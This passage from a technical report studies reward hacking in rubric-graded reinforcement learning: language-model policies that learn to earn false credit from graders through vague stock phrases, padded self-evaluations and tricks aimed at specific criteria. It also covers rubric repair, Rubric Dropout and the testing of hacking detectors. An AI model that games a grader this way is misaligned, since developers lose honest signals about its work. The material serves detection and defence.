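| Replace an abstract quality with something observable | "Reasons well" becomes "states its assumptions and intermediate steps" |
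| Describe a known trick | Citing papers without discussing them doesn't show expertise |
| Make one requirement a precondition | Style earns little unless the answer is correct |

The score cap and the precondition could ease the blank-page problem, because they limit the score of a flawed answer without awarding points to a blank one.

Each repaired criterion can have at most 150 words and two clauses against gaming, and it can't use examples tied to one topic. These limits keep a criterion from growing into a list of past tricks. The researchers accept a rewrite only if fewer attacks succeed on held-out examples. The stricter version of the procedure also requires that agreement between graders not fall on those examples.

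| Version of the rubrics | Successful attacks | Agreement between graders | Accuracy in predicting human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Repaired, with agreement protected | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Repaired, with agreement ignored | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

The repairs lowered the verified fool rate, the share of attacks that succeed, on all four preference datasets from which the researchers derived rubrics. With agreement protected, the rate fell by 6.5 to 15.9 percentage points. But more than a third of attacks still succeeded, and the repaired rubrics were no better at identifying the answers people prefer.

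When graders agree less, a developer looking for gaming has to sort through more disagreements over ordinary answers. The version that ignores agreement prevents more attacks, but it makes a second grader's rejections harder to interpret. Roy and colleagues didn't train a policy on the repaired rubrics, so it's uncertain how much gaming the repairs would prevent in training.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, apply the same idea to rubrics written for a single prompt. They identify two faults in rubrics that a language model writes directly from the question. One is an omitted criterion, as when a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France and so gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. The other is an underspecified criterion. If a rubric asks for a definition of convergence without stating what the definition must contain,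 a wrong definition passes.

Their method, RubricArmor, repeats five steps:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy the whole rubric despite a serious defect.
2. A grader applies the rubric. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge confirms that the defect is present and makes the answer substantially worse.
4. A repair model rewrites the rubric to detect the defect.
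5. The grader must now give the answer a lower score, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. Every criterion has to check a single requirement, avoid overlapping with the others, and state the facts the grader needs. Stating the facts makes errors easier to catch but narrows the criterion. For example, "describes Lyme disease as viral" is easier to grade than "makes a false claim", but it misses every other false claim.

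The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs where one answer in each pair was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score in 77.1% of pairs on average, compared with 74.0% for the strongest competing method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question. The average fell to 71.7% when RubricArmor wrote no actual answers and to 72.8% when it did not try to exploit the rubric.

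This test measures whether a rubric identifies good answers. It gives only indirect evidence about gaming, because nobody wrote the answer pairs to exploit these rubrics. Reinforcement learning is a more relevant test, and RubricArmor gave the best results there in 13 of 15 settings across three policies. However, all of the method's agents ran on a single model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, so a defect that this model doesn't detect could survive every round. It would be better to use a different model as the quality judge.

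### Checking a rubric against known outcomes

For some agent tasks, a program can check whether the agent succeeded, so researchers can test a rubric without relying on another grader's opinion. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks whose environment compares the final state of a database with the correct one. The grader sees the agent's actions, the tools' responses and the conversation, but not the result of that comparison.

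Their method, RubricForge, starts with agent runs whose true outcomes are known. It repeatedly rewrites the grading rubric so that the grader's verdicts match those outcomes more often, then fixes the wording and tests it on other tasks. The main measure is the false-pass rate:

$$\text{false-pass rate}=\frac{\text{failed runs that the grader passes}}{\text{all failed runs}}$$

The false-pass rate was 11.5% with RubricForge's rubric and 17.3% with a generic one. Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as many false passes, but the reduction is about one third.

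The difference comes from three runs, which the generic rubric passed and the new one correctly failed. The rates are consistent with nine false passes for the generic rubric and six for the new one, among 52 runs that actually failed. If the two rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same one a quarter of the time. The rubrics' overall agreement with true outcomes also did not differ significantly. On WebShop, a set of online shopping tasks, the new rubric ranked the runs slightly better, but the generic rubric's scores were closer to the true ones.

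The result is therefore weak evidence for this method, but the procedure is still useful because it can expose mistakes that all the graders share. Written answers have no database to check against, so a developer could use experts' labels instead.

A rubric can also influence verdicts in ways its author didn't intend. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a grader's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the question or the answer. The grader was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the criteria came from HealthBench and ResearchRubrics, a collection of rubrics for research questions. The classifiers did better than chance on both datasets, even after the researchers corrected for one verdict being more common.

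This could have an innocent explanation. If a criterion requires an obscure fact, most answers will fail it, and a classifier can learn to predict failure from the criterion's wording. The researchers therefore also changed either the answer or the criterion so that the correct verdict should reverse.

| What changed | Answers graded | Verdicts that reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, from meeting the criterion to violating it | Written by Mistral-7B for the test | 37.7% |
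| The criterion, to its opposite | From Gemma | 16.8% |
| The criterion, to its opposite | From Llama | 32.2% |

A perfect grader given perfect reversals would score 100% in every row. Some of the shortfall may come from the test, because Mistral-7B wrote the reversed answers and criteria and may not always have reversed their meaning. The grader is also small and much weaker than any a developer would choose as a second grader. Bagaria and colleagues don't claim that the wording caused the verdicts.

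The test is still worth repeating on any grader, particularly for a rubric with penalties. A grader that gives the same verdict to "recommends burning the tick" and "does not recommend burning the tick" can't reliably grade absence criteria. If both graders have this weakness, they will agree with each other, so regrading won't reveal it.

### Changing the criteria during training

According to Mahmoud and colleagues, *AdvancedIF* (He et al., 2025) reports that policies added artifacts and long evaluations of their own work to fool the grader, and it proposes adding criteria against such behaviour. These criteria discourage the known tricks and also make them easier to catch, because a second grader then has a specific criterion on which to reject them. However, a policy may still discover a trick that no one anticipated, which a fixed list of criteria won't cover.

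Another approach is to update the rubric as the policy changes. Rezaei and colleagues' *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) obtains new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics to train systems that carry out research. Mahmoud and colleagues cite both for the argument that rubrics written before training can miss behaviours and faults that emerge later.

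Updating a rubric makes reward hacking harder to detect. If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while the criteria are changing, the answers may have improved or the new criteria may be easier to meet. A developer who updates the training rubric therefore needs a fixed rubric for the test prompts to keep both graders' scores comparable over time.

Rubric Dropout keeps the wording as it is but changes which criteria count at each step. Yang and colleagues, whose policies showed the clearest declines in the reference score, developed it as a remedy. The first grader still judges every criterion, but the training program leaves out a random fraction $f$ of them when it calculates the reward:

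$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the first grader accepts it, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. At least three criteria count at every step, and tests use the full rubric. The method needs no extra grader calls.

All answers to the same prompt share one mask (one set of values $m_k$). If one tick answer were scored only on the tweezers and another only on the rash and fever, their scores could differ because of the criteria chosen rather than the quality of the answers. The program draws a new mask at every step.

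A policy can therefore no longer count on a reward for satisfying one generic criterion. Yang and colleagues explain the effect by looking at how far an answer's points exceed the group's average. Let $\delta_k$ be the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. If each criterion counts with probability $1-f$ independently of the others, the answer's lead $u$ has the following mean and variance:

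$$E[u]=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \text{Var}[u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two answers are each 4 points ahead, one because of a single criterion worth 4 points and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. With half the criteria left out, both lead by 2 points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The reward is therefore less reliable for an answer that depends on one trick than for an answer that is better in several ways. The researchers regard this as a motivating intuition, not an established mechanism.

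The table shows the average reference score between steps 400 and 600, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Subject | Policy size (parameters) | No dropout | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Medicine | 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medicine | 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
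| Science | 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The largest gains were 3.0 percentage points in medicine and 7.0 in science. False credit also fell. In the largest science policy, the first grader accepted and the second rejected 37.3% of criteria, and this share fell to 29.5% when about half the criteria were left out.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The policy trained with dropout still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. The peaks were about equally high, so a developer who uses a second grader to find the peak and stops training there would gain little from dropout. Dropout is most useful when training has to continue or when regular checks with a strong grader are too expensive. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

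The method works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version called Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and leaves out whole groups. It raised the reference score and reduced false credit further in both subjects and at all three policy sizes. Writing criteria that don't overlap, as RubricArmor requires, would address the same problem.

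They also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group. For the largest medical policy, this lowered the late reference score from 28.2% with ordinary training to 27.0%. This may be because the method puts more weight on criteria that the policy is starting to game.

### Hiding the rubric from the policy

Keeping the rubric secret doesn't prevent gaming. The policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained were given only the questions, yet they learned from the scores what the first grader would accept. The researchers didn't train a policy with access to the rubric for comparison, so they didn't test the effect of secrecy itself.

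Seeing the rubric makes it much easier to score well. In the researchers' checks on the self-internalization gap, a medical policy's rubric-guided answers got about twice the highest score its ordinary answers reached. The panel gave those scores, so the gain wasn't simply false credit from a weak initial grader. But the scores don't show whether the answers were better overall, and an answer tailored to a list of criteria may well exploit whatever the list omits.

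Hiding the rubric is therefore more likely to hinder deliberate tailoring than habits learned from rewards. The attackers in the PReMISE and RubricArmor experiments could read the criteria they attacked, so their success rates may overstate what an attacker could achieve without seeing them. However, if an agent receives a list of failed criteria after each draft, those lists will soon reveal much of a hidden rubric.

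If the whole rubric is hidden, an agent may fail a legitimate requirement that nobody told it about. A developer can state the task's requirements openly while keeping the exact criteria and weights private. To measure the effect of secrecy, the developer could run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the rubric, then compare the first grader's gain with the gain in rubric-free comparisons. If only the first grader's score improves when the agent can read the rubric, the agent is probably tailoring its work to the rubric's wording.

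### Whether longer and stricter rubrics backfire

All these changes tend to make a rubric longer. One objection is that every added criterion is another opportunity to collect points. Another is that detailed rubrics take too much work to write.

The number of criteria in a rubric is, alone, a poor guide to how easily attacks succeed. Roy and colleagues tested rubrics from six methods, and across these the correlation between the number of criteria and the attack success rate is about 0.05. Attacks succeeded 51.7% of the time against rubrics averaging 2.8 criteria and 50.2% of the time against those averaging 26.2. Two methods that both produced 20 criteria had rates of 29.7% and 46.4%. The 29.7% rate is less impressive than it looks, because that method's criteria were so narrow that only about 3% of them applied to a typical prompt in one dataset.

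This evidence is limited because each attack targets a single criterion, so the success rate doesn't count the extra opportunities for gaming in a longer rubric. The objection remains plausible for presence criteria, since answers that satisfied more of them tended to be longer and contain more false claims. It is weaker for splitting a criterion, which leaves the total weight unchanged, and for penalties, which give a policy fewer ways to raise its score by adding material.

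Stricter wording reduced successful attacks in the PReMISE repairs, but it also somewhat reduced agreement between graders. There is also some evidence against very short rubrics. When Yang and colleagues left out about 60% of the criteria at each step, the reference score late in training was half a point lower than with ordinary training. They had expected a decline once the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. But the drop is small and comes from one run.

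The objection about extra work is stronger. Yang and colleagues left the rubric's wording unchanged partly because writing negative criteria takes more work. RubricArmor automates that work, but each round can require an attack, two gradings, a quality judgement, a repair and a review. At one call per step, seven rounds would take 42 calls per prompt, or about 526,000 for the 12,519 medical training prompts that Mahmoud and colleagues used. That is roughly half the number of answers their first grader scored in one training run. However, the developer only has to do this once and can reuse the rubrics in later runs.

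Rewriting only the criteria that cause trouble takes less work. A developer can regrade a few hundred answers from a short training run, add up the weight of the false credit for each type of criterion, and start with the types that account for most of it. Generic criteria that recur across many prompts are good candidates, because rewriting one improves every rubric that contains it.

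## Testing the detector and settling disputed flags

A flag is a claim by a second grader, a panel or a reviewer that an answer got credit it didn't deserve. Some flags are wrong, and a developer who acts on all of them may replace a sound grader or penalise good answers. The developer can test how reliable a detector is by running it on answers whose correct labels are known.

### Answers with known labels

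The test set should include ordinary answers, answers with planted gaming, and honest answers that merely look formulaic.

For the ordinary answers, experts mark each criterion as met or unmet without seeing any grader's verdict. Comparing total scores isn't enough, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out.

A random sample may contain little gaming, so the developer also has to add known cases. For example, someone can take a sound answer, replace its advice about a rash and a fever with "Stay attentive to your health", and record which criterion should now fail. Some of the added cases should use tricks that the detector's instructions don't mention. Others should come from late in a training run where the policy learned to game the rubric, because a policy's gaming may be subtler than a person's edits.

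Honest but formulaic answers test for the opposite mistake, which is flagging good answers. For example, a hospital's leaflets may all open with a bulleted summary and end with the same advice to see a doctor. A detector that flags them is reacting to their format and will flag many other good answers too.

Research on essay scoring shows why planted cases matter. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) tested e-rater, a program that scores essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. They told writing experts how e-rater worked and invited them to write essays that it would score higher or lower than they deserved. Two trained readers, who didn't know what each writer intended, scored the same essays. According to a summary in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (edited by Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014), e-rater overscored 26 of the 30 essays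 meant to score too high but underscored only 10 of the 24 meant to score too low. One successful trick was repeating the same paragraphs several times.

The same researchers had also compared e-rater with human readers on essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students, who were not trying to fool it. The table shows how often two scores were within one point of each other on the six-point scale.

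| Scores compared | Ordinary essays | Essays from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 99% | 92% |
| E-rater and a human reader | 93% | About 65% |

The writers and prompts differed between the studies, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, the readers' agreement fell by 7 points and e-rater's by 28. A developer who had tested e-rater only on ordinary essays would have had little warning of the larger drop.

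### Precision, recall and agreement beyond chance

Let $TP$ be the number of gamed answers that the detector flags, $FP$ the number of honest answers that it flags, and $FN$ the number of gamed answers that it misses. Then:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of gaming that the detector catches. F1 combines them as $2\,TP/(2\,TP+FP+FN)$.

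A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are right, depends on how common gaming is, so precision measured on a test set full of planted gaming is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use. Suppose a detector catches 80% of gamed answers and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are gamed, it flags 40 of them and about 48 honest answers, so only 45% of its flags are right. If 500 are gamed, it flags 400 of them and 25 honest answers, so 94% of its flags are right.

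The share of verdicts that are correct is even less informative. This detector is right about 94.2% of the answers, while a detector that never flags anything is right about 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and rescaling the result so that perfect agreement is 1, as Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity does. Chance here means assigning the same number of flags at random. The detector that never flags anything has a kappa of 0. This detector has an expected agreement of 87.1%, which gives a kappa of 0.55. Kappa can also measure agreement between two people. *Computer Reader Agreement for the GRE Writing Assessment*, which used data from about 1,500 examinees, recommends reporting it routinely because two readers can often agree by chance.

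Recall is harder to measure than precision. To estimate precision, experts only have to read the flagged answers. The 10 missed cases are among 912 unflagged answers, and a small random sample may well contain none of them. Planted cases avoid this problem, but they measure recall only for the tricks someone thought to plant.

### Requiring two detectors to agree

A developer can raise precision by acting only on answers that both of two detectors flag. The table assumes both have the error rates above. The correlated row uses the earlier formula for shared errors.

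| Rule | Gamed answers flagged, out of 50 | Honest answers flagged, out of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 40 | 48 | 45% |
| Two detectors, independent errors | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |
| Two detectors, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 36 | 25 | 59% |
| Two detectors, identical errors | 40 | 48 | 45% |

If the detectors' errors are independent, precision rises to about 93%, but both detectors flag only 32 of the 50 gamed answers. Adding the second detector raises the cost without changing the results if the errors are identical.

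The developer can estimate the correlation between two detectors' errors by counting how many honest answers in the labelled test set both flag. If each flags 5% of honest answers, independent detectors would both flag about one in 400. If both flag one in 40, they share a weakness, perhaps a tendency to flag numbered lists.

### How closely the panel matches experts

The exploitation rates that Mahmoud and colleagues report depend on their panel's verdicts, so they compared the panel and both first graders with medical and science experts. In each field, the experts had labelled answers to 100 prompts, covering about 3,200 criteria in total. The comparison used macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for criteria the experts passed and the F1 score for criteria they failed.

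| Grader | Macro-F1, medicine | Macro-F1, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak first grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong first grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (panel) | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (panel) | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (panel) | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

Mahmoud and colleagues say that the panel members' scores, from 79.4 to 81.3, are in the range of agreement between human experts on HealthBench and on PRBench, a set of professional tasks with expert-written rubrics. This comparison matters because experts disagree with one another about borderline answers, so even an excellent grader couldn't match them perfectly. But the HealthBench and PRBench figures come from other experts grading other answers, so they don't show how closely the experts in this test would have agreed with one another.

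GPT-4o-mini trails every other grader in both fields, which supports the claim that it is the weaker grader. The results don't show that the panel is more accurate than GPT-OSS-120B, so when the panel rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, they provide no strong reason to trust either verdict over the other.

The researchers also cite the panel's agreement with experts as support for treating the exploitation rate as a lower bound. Macro-F1 can't establish that, because it doesn't separate wrong rejections from wrong acceptances. The detector in the 1,000-answer example has a macro-F1 of about 77 even though most of its flags are wrong. The panel's precision is probably far better than that detector's, because unmet criteria are much more common than one in 20. But a developer would need the precision of the panel's rejections to know whether those rejections overstate gaming.

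The last row of the table suggests that the panel members often disagree with the experts on the same criteria. If half the criteria were unmet and each member erred independently on 20% of all criteria, requiring all three to reject would lower macro-F1 from 80 to about 74, because one lenient member can block a correct rejection. The actual score hardly changed. The members may be making the same mistakes, or they may all be right where an expert was wrong. To find out, a second expert would need to read the same cases.

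The test also used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, graded with other rubrics. Those models had not trained against the graders in the study, so this resembles testing e-rater on ordinary essays. Mahmoud and colleagues accept that the result validates the panel as a rubric grader in general, not on their own training runs. Experts could check the panel more directly by labeling a few hundred criteria from the last checkpoints, including some that the panel accepted.

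### The audit of CHERRL's onsets

CHERRL, the training environment with a planted bias, defines the onset of gaming by thresholds on the reward gap and on how common the shortcut is. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests whether people can reliably see the shortcut around the onset. Five of the paper's authors labelled 120 answers from four of the six runs, with 10 per run from before the onset, 10 from around it and 10 from after it. The answers were shuffled, and each author saw the prompt, the answer and a definition of the shortcut, but not the training step, the reward or the others' labels. They labelled an answer 0 if the shortcut was absent, 1 if it was weak or occasional, and 2 if it dominated the answer.

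| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Identical labels, average over pairs of authors | 85.1% |
| Weighted kappa, average over pairs | 0.874 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all five authors | 0.897 |
| All five gave the same label | 85 of 120 answers |
| At least four gave the same label | 101 of 120 answers |

The weighted kappa counts a disagreement between 0 and 2 four times as heavily as one between neighbouring labels. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement but measures agreement across the whole group at once. Of the 35 answers without a unanimous label, 34 involved only neighbouring labels.

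This is good evidence that people who know what to look for can recognise these shortcuts consistently, but it is weaker evidence for the onset dates. The published results show how much the authors agreed with each other, but not how their labels changed from before the onset to after it. Five people could agree on every label, and those labels could still show that the shortcut became common 50 steps earlier than the thresholds suggest.

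The annotators had also designed the study and practised on shared examples before they started. Hiding the training steps from them kept them from favouring the expected dates, but they still shared an understanding of each shortcut that outsiders might not have. A stronger audit would use outside readers, publish the average label for each period, and ask some readers to find the shortcut without being given a definition.

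### Essay scoring and the third reader

Testing organisations have long had to settle disagreements between graders. ETS, which runs the GRE, says that admissions and licensing tests typically have more than one person score each response and resolve any discrepancies.

For GRE essays, Wendler and Bridgeman describe a version that includes e-rater:

1. A trained reader scores the essay, and e-rater scores it separately.
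2. If the two scores match after rounding, the reader's score stands.
3. If they differ, another reader scores the essay, and the two readers' scores are averaged.
4. If the readers differ by more than a point, a further reader scores it.

ETS uses e-rater's score only to decide which essays get another reading, and the score never counts toward the final result. ETS chose this design after finding that e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. Averaging the two scores would have carried some of that bias into examinees' results.

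A developer can use a second grader in the same way, to decide which answers people should read. If two model graders make the same mistake, though, they will agree and nobody will read the answer, whereas every GRE essay gets at least one human reading. The developer should therefore have people review a random sample of the agreed verdicts as well as the disputed ones.

### Deciding who was wrong

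Someone settling a dispute should read the criterion first, then the passage each grader relied on, and then the graders' explanations. Hiding which grader gave which verdict keeps that person from siding with the stronger model out of habit. A detector's stated confidence shouldn't count for much. In one trial, CHERRL's detection agent issued a confident alert with the wrong onset.

A careful reader can settle many disputes without an expert. An expert should decide those that require specialist knowledge and those on which two readers disagree. The developer then records what was at fault. The three disputes below are over the criterion "Tells the reader to watch for both a rash and a fever over the following weeks". In each, the first grader gave credit and the second refused it.

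| What the answer tells the reader | What was at fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay attentive to your health in the weeks that follow." | The first grader, because the answer names neither symptom | Count it as false credit |
| "For the next month, check for red patches on the skin and a high temperature." | The flag, because the answer meets the criterion in other words | Add it to the honest cases in the test set |
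| "Watch for a rash and a fever." | The rubric, because it doesn't say whether the answer must mention the weeks | Reword the criterion and grade the answers again |

Researchers can use these records to correct the headline figures. If the exploitation rate is 40% and experts uphold three quarters of a random sample of the rejections, weighted the same way as the rate, then about 30% of the newly credited weight was undeserved. The true figure may be higher, because the panel also misses some false credit. A large share of rubric faults would mean that the graders were mostly disagreeing about what the criteria meant.

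Other people should be able to check these decisions. CAISI recommends publishing transcripts, or at least a representative part of them, along with the method of review. Public logs for SWE-bench let outsiders assess how much a newly discovered loophole had affected the leaderboard.

### Uncertainty that reports leave out

An error rate from a small test can be misleading. If a detector wrongly flags 5 of 100 honest test answers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. With 80% recall and 50 gamed answers in 1,000, precision would be 66% at the low end of that range and 27% at the high end. When gaming is rare, the developer should therefore spend much of the labelling budget on honest answers.

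The number of prompts also limits precision. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts (an invented figure), an average over 300 prompts has a margin of error of about 0.03. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak grader, the reference score fell by 0.02 after its peak, which is smaller than that margin. Comparing the same prompts at the peak and at the later step reduces the margin. Grading more criteria per prompt helps less than adding prompts, because verdicts on the same answer tend to be correlated.

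Two training runs with the same settings but different random seeds can also learn different habits. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, and they point out that their confidence intervals cover only variation between test prompts. A narrow interval around one run's curve doesn't show that another run would produce a similar one.

A company may update the model behind a grading service, so an apparent decline between two checkpoints may come from the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues used a fixed, dated release of GPT-4.1 for their HealthBench scores. Where no fixed version is available, the developer can keep a few hundred labelled answers and grade them again at every checkpoint. Because the answers stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the grader. A developer that saves all the policy's answers can also grade the whole run again with one version of the grader.

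### When flags become rewards

If a developer subtracts points for every flag during training, the detector becomes part of the first grader, and its measured recall no longer applies.

Suppose the detector has 80% recall because it catches all 40 answers that use stock phrases and none of the 10 that state invented facts. Penalizing flagged answers teaches the policy to drop the stock phrases. Invented facts still earn credit and are not penalized, so they may spread to 60 answers. The unchanged detector would then have zero recall, and the number of gamed answers would have risen from 50 to 60.

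False flags also do harm. If the detector tends to flag numbered steps, the policy will learn to avoid them, even when numbering would make instructions easier to follow.

A penalty can still be worthwhile if it removes a common trick. Later versions of e-rater send essays with repeated paragraphs straight to human readers, which stops that trick but not others. After adding a penalty, the developer needs a new grader whose verdicts aren't used in training or selection.

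If the developer rewrites the detector's instructions until it catches every planted case in the labelled test set, its score on those cases will overstate how well it catches new ones. The developer should therefore hold back part of the set until the instructions are final. After each new round of training, the developer should create new planted cases and have experts label a new sample of the policy's answers.
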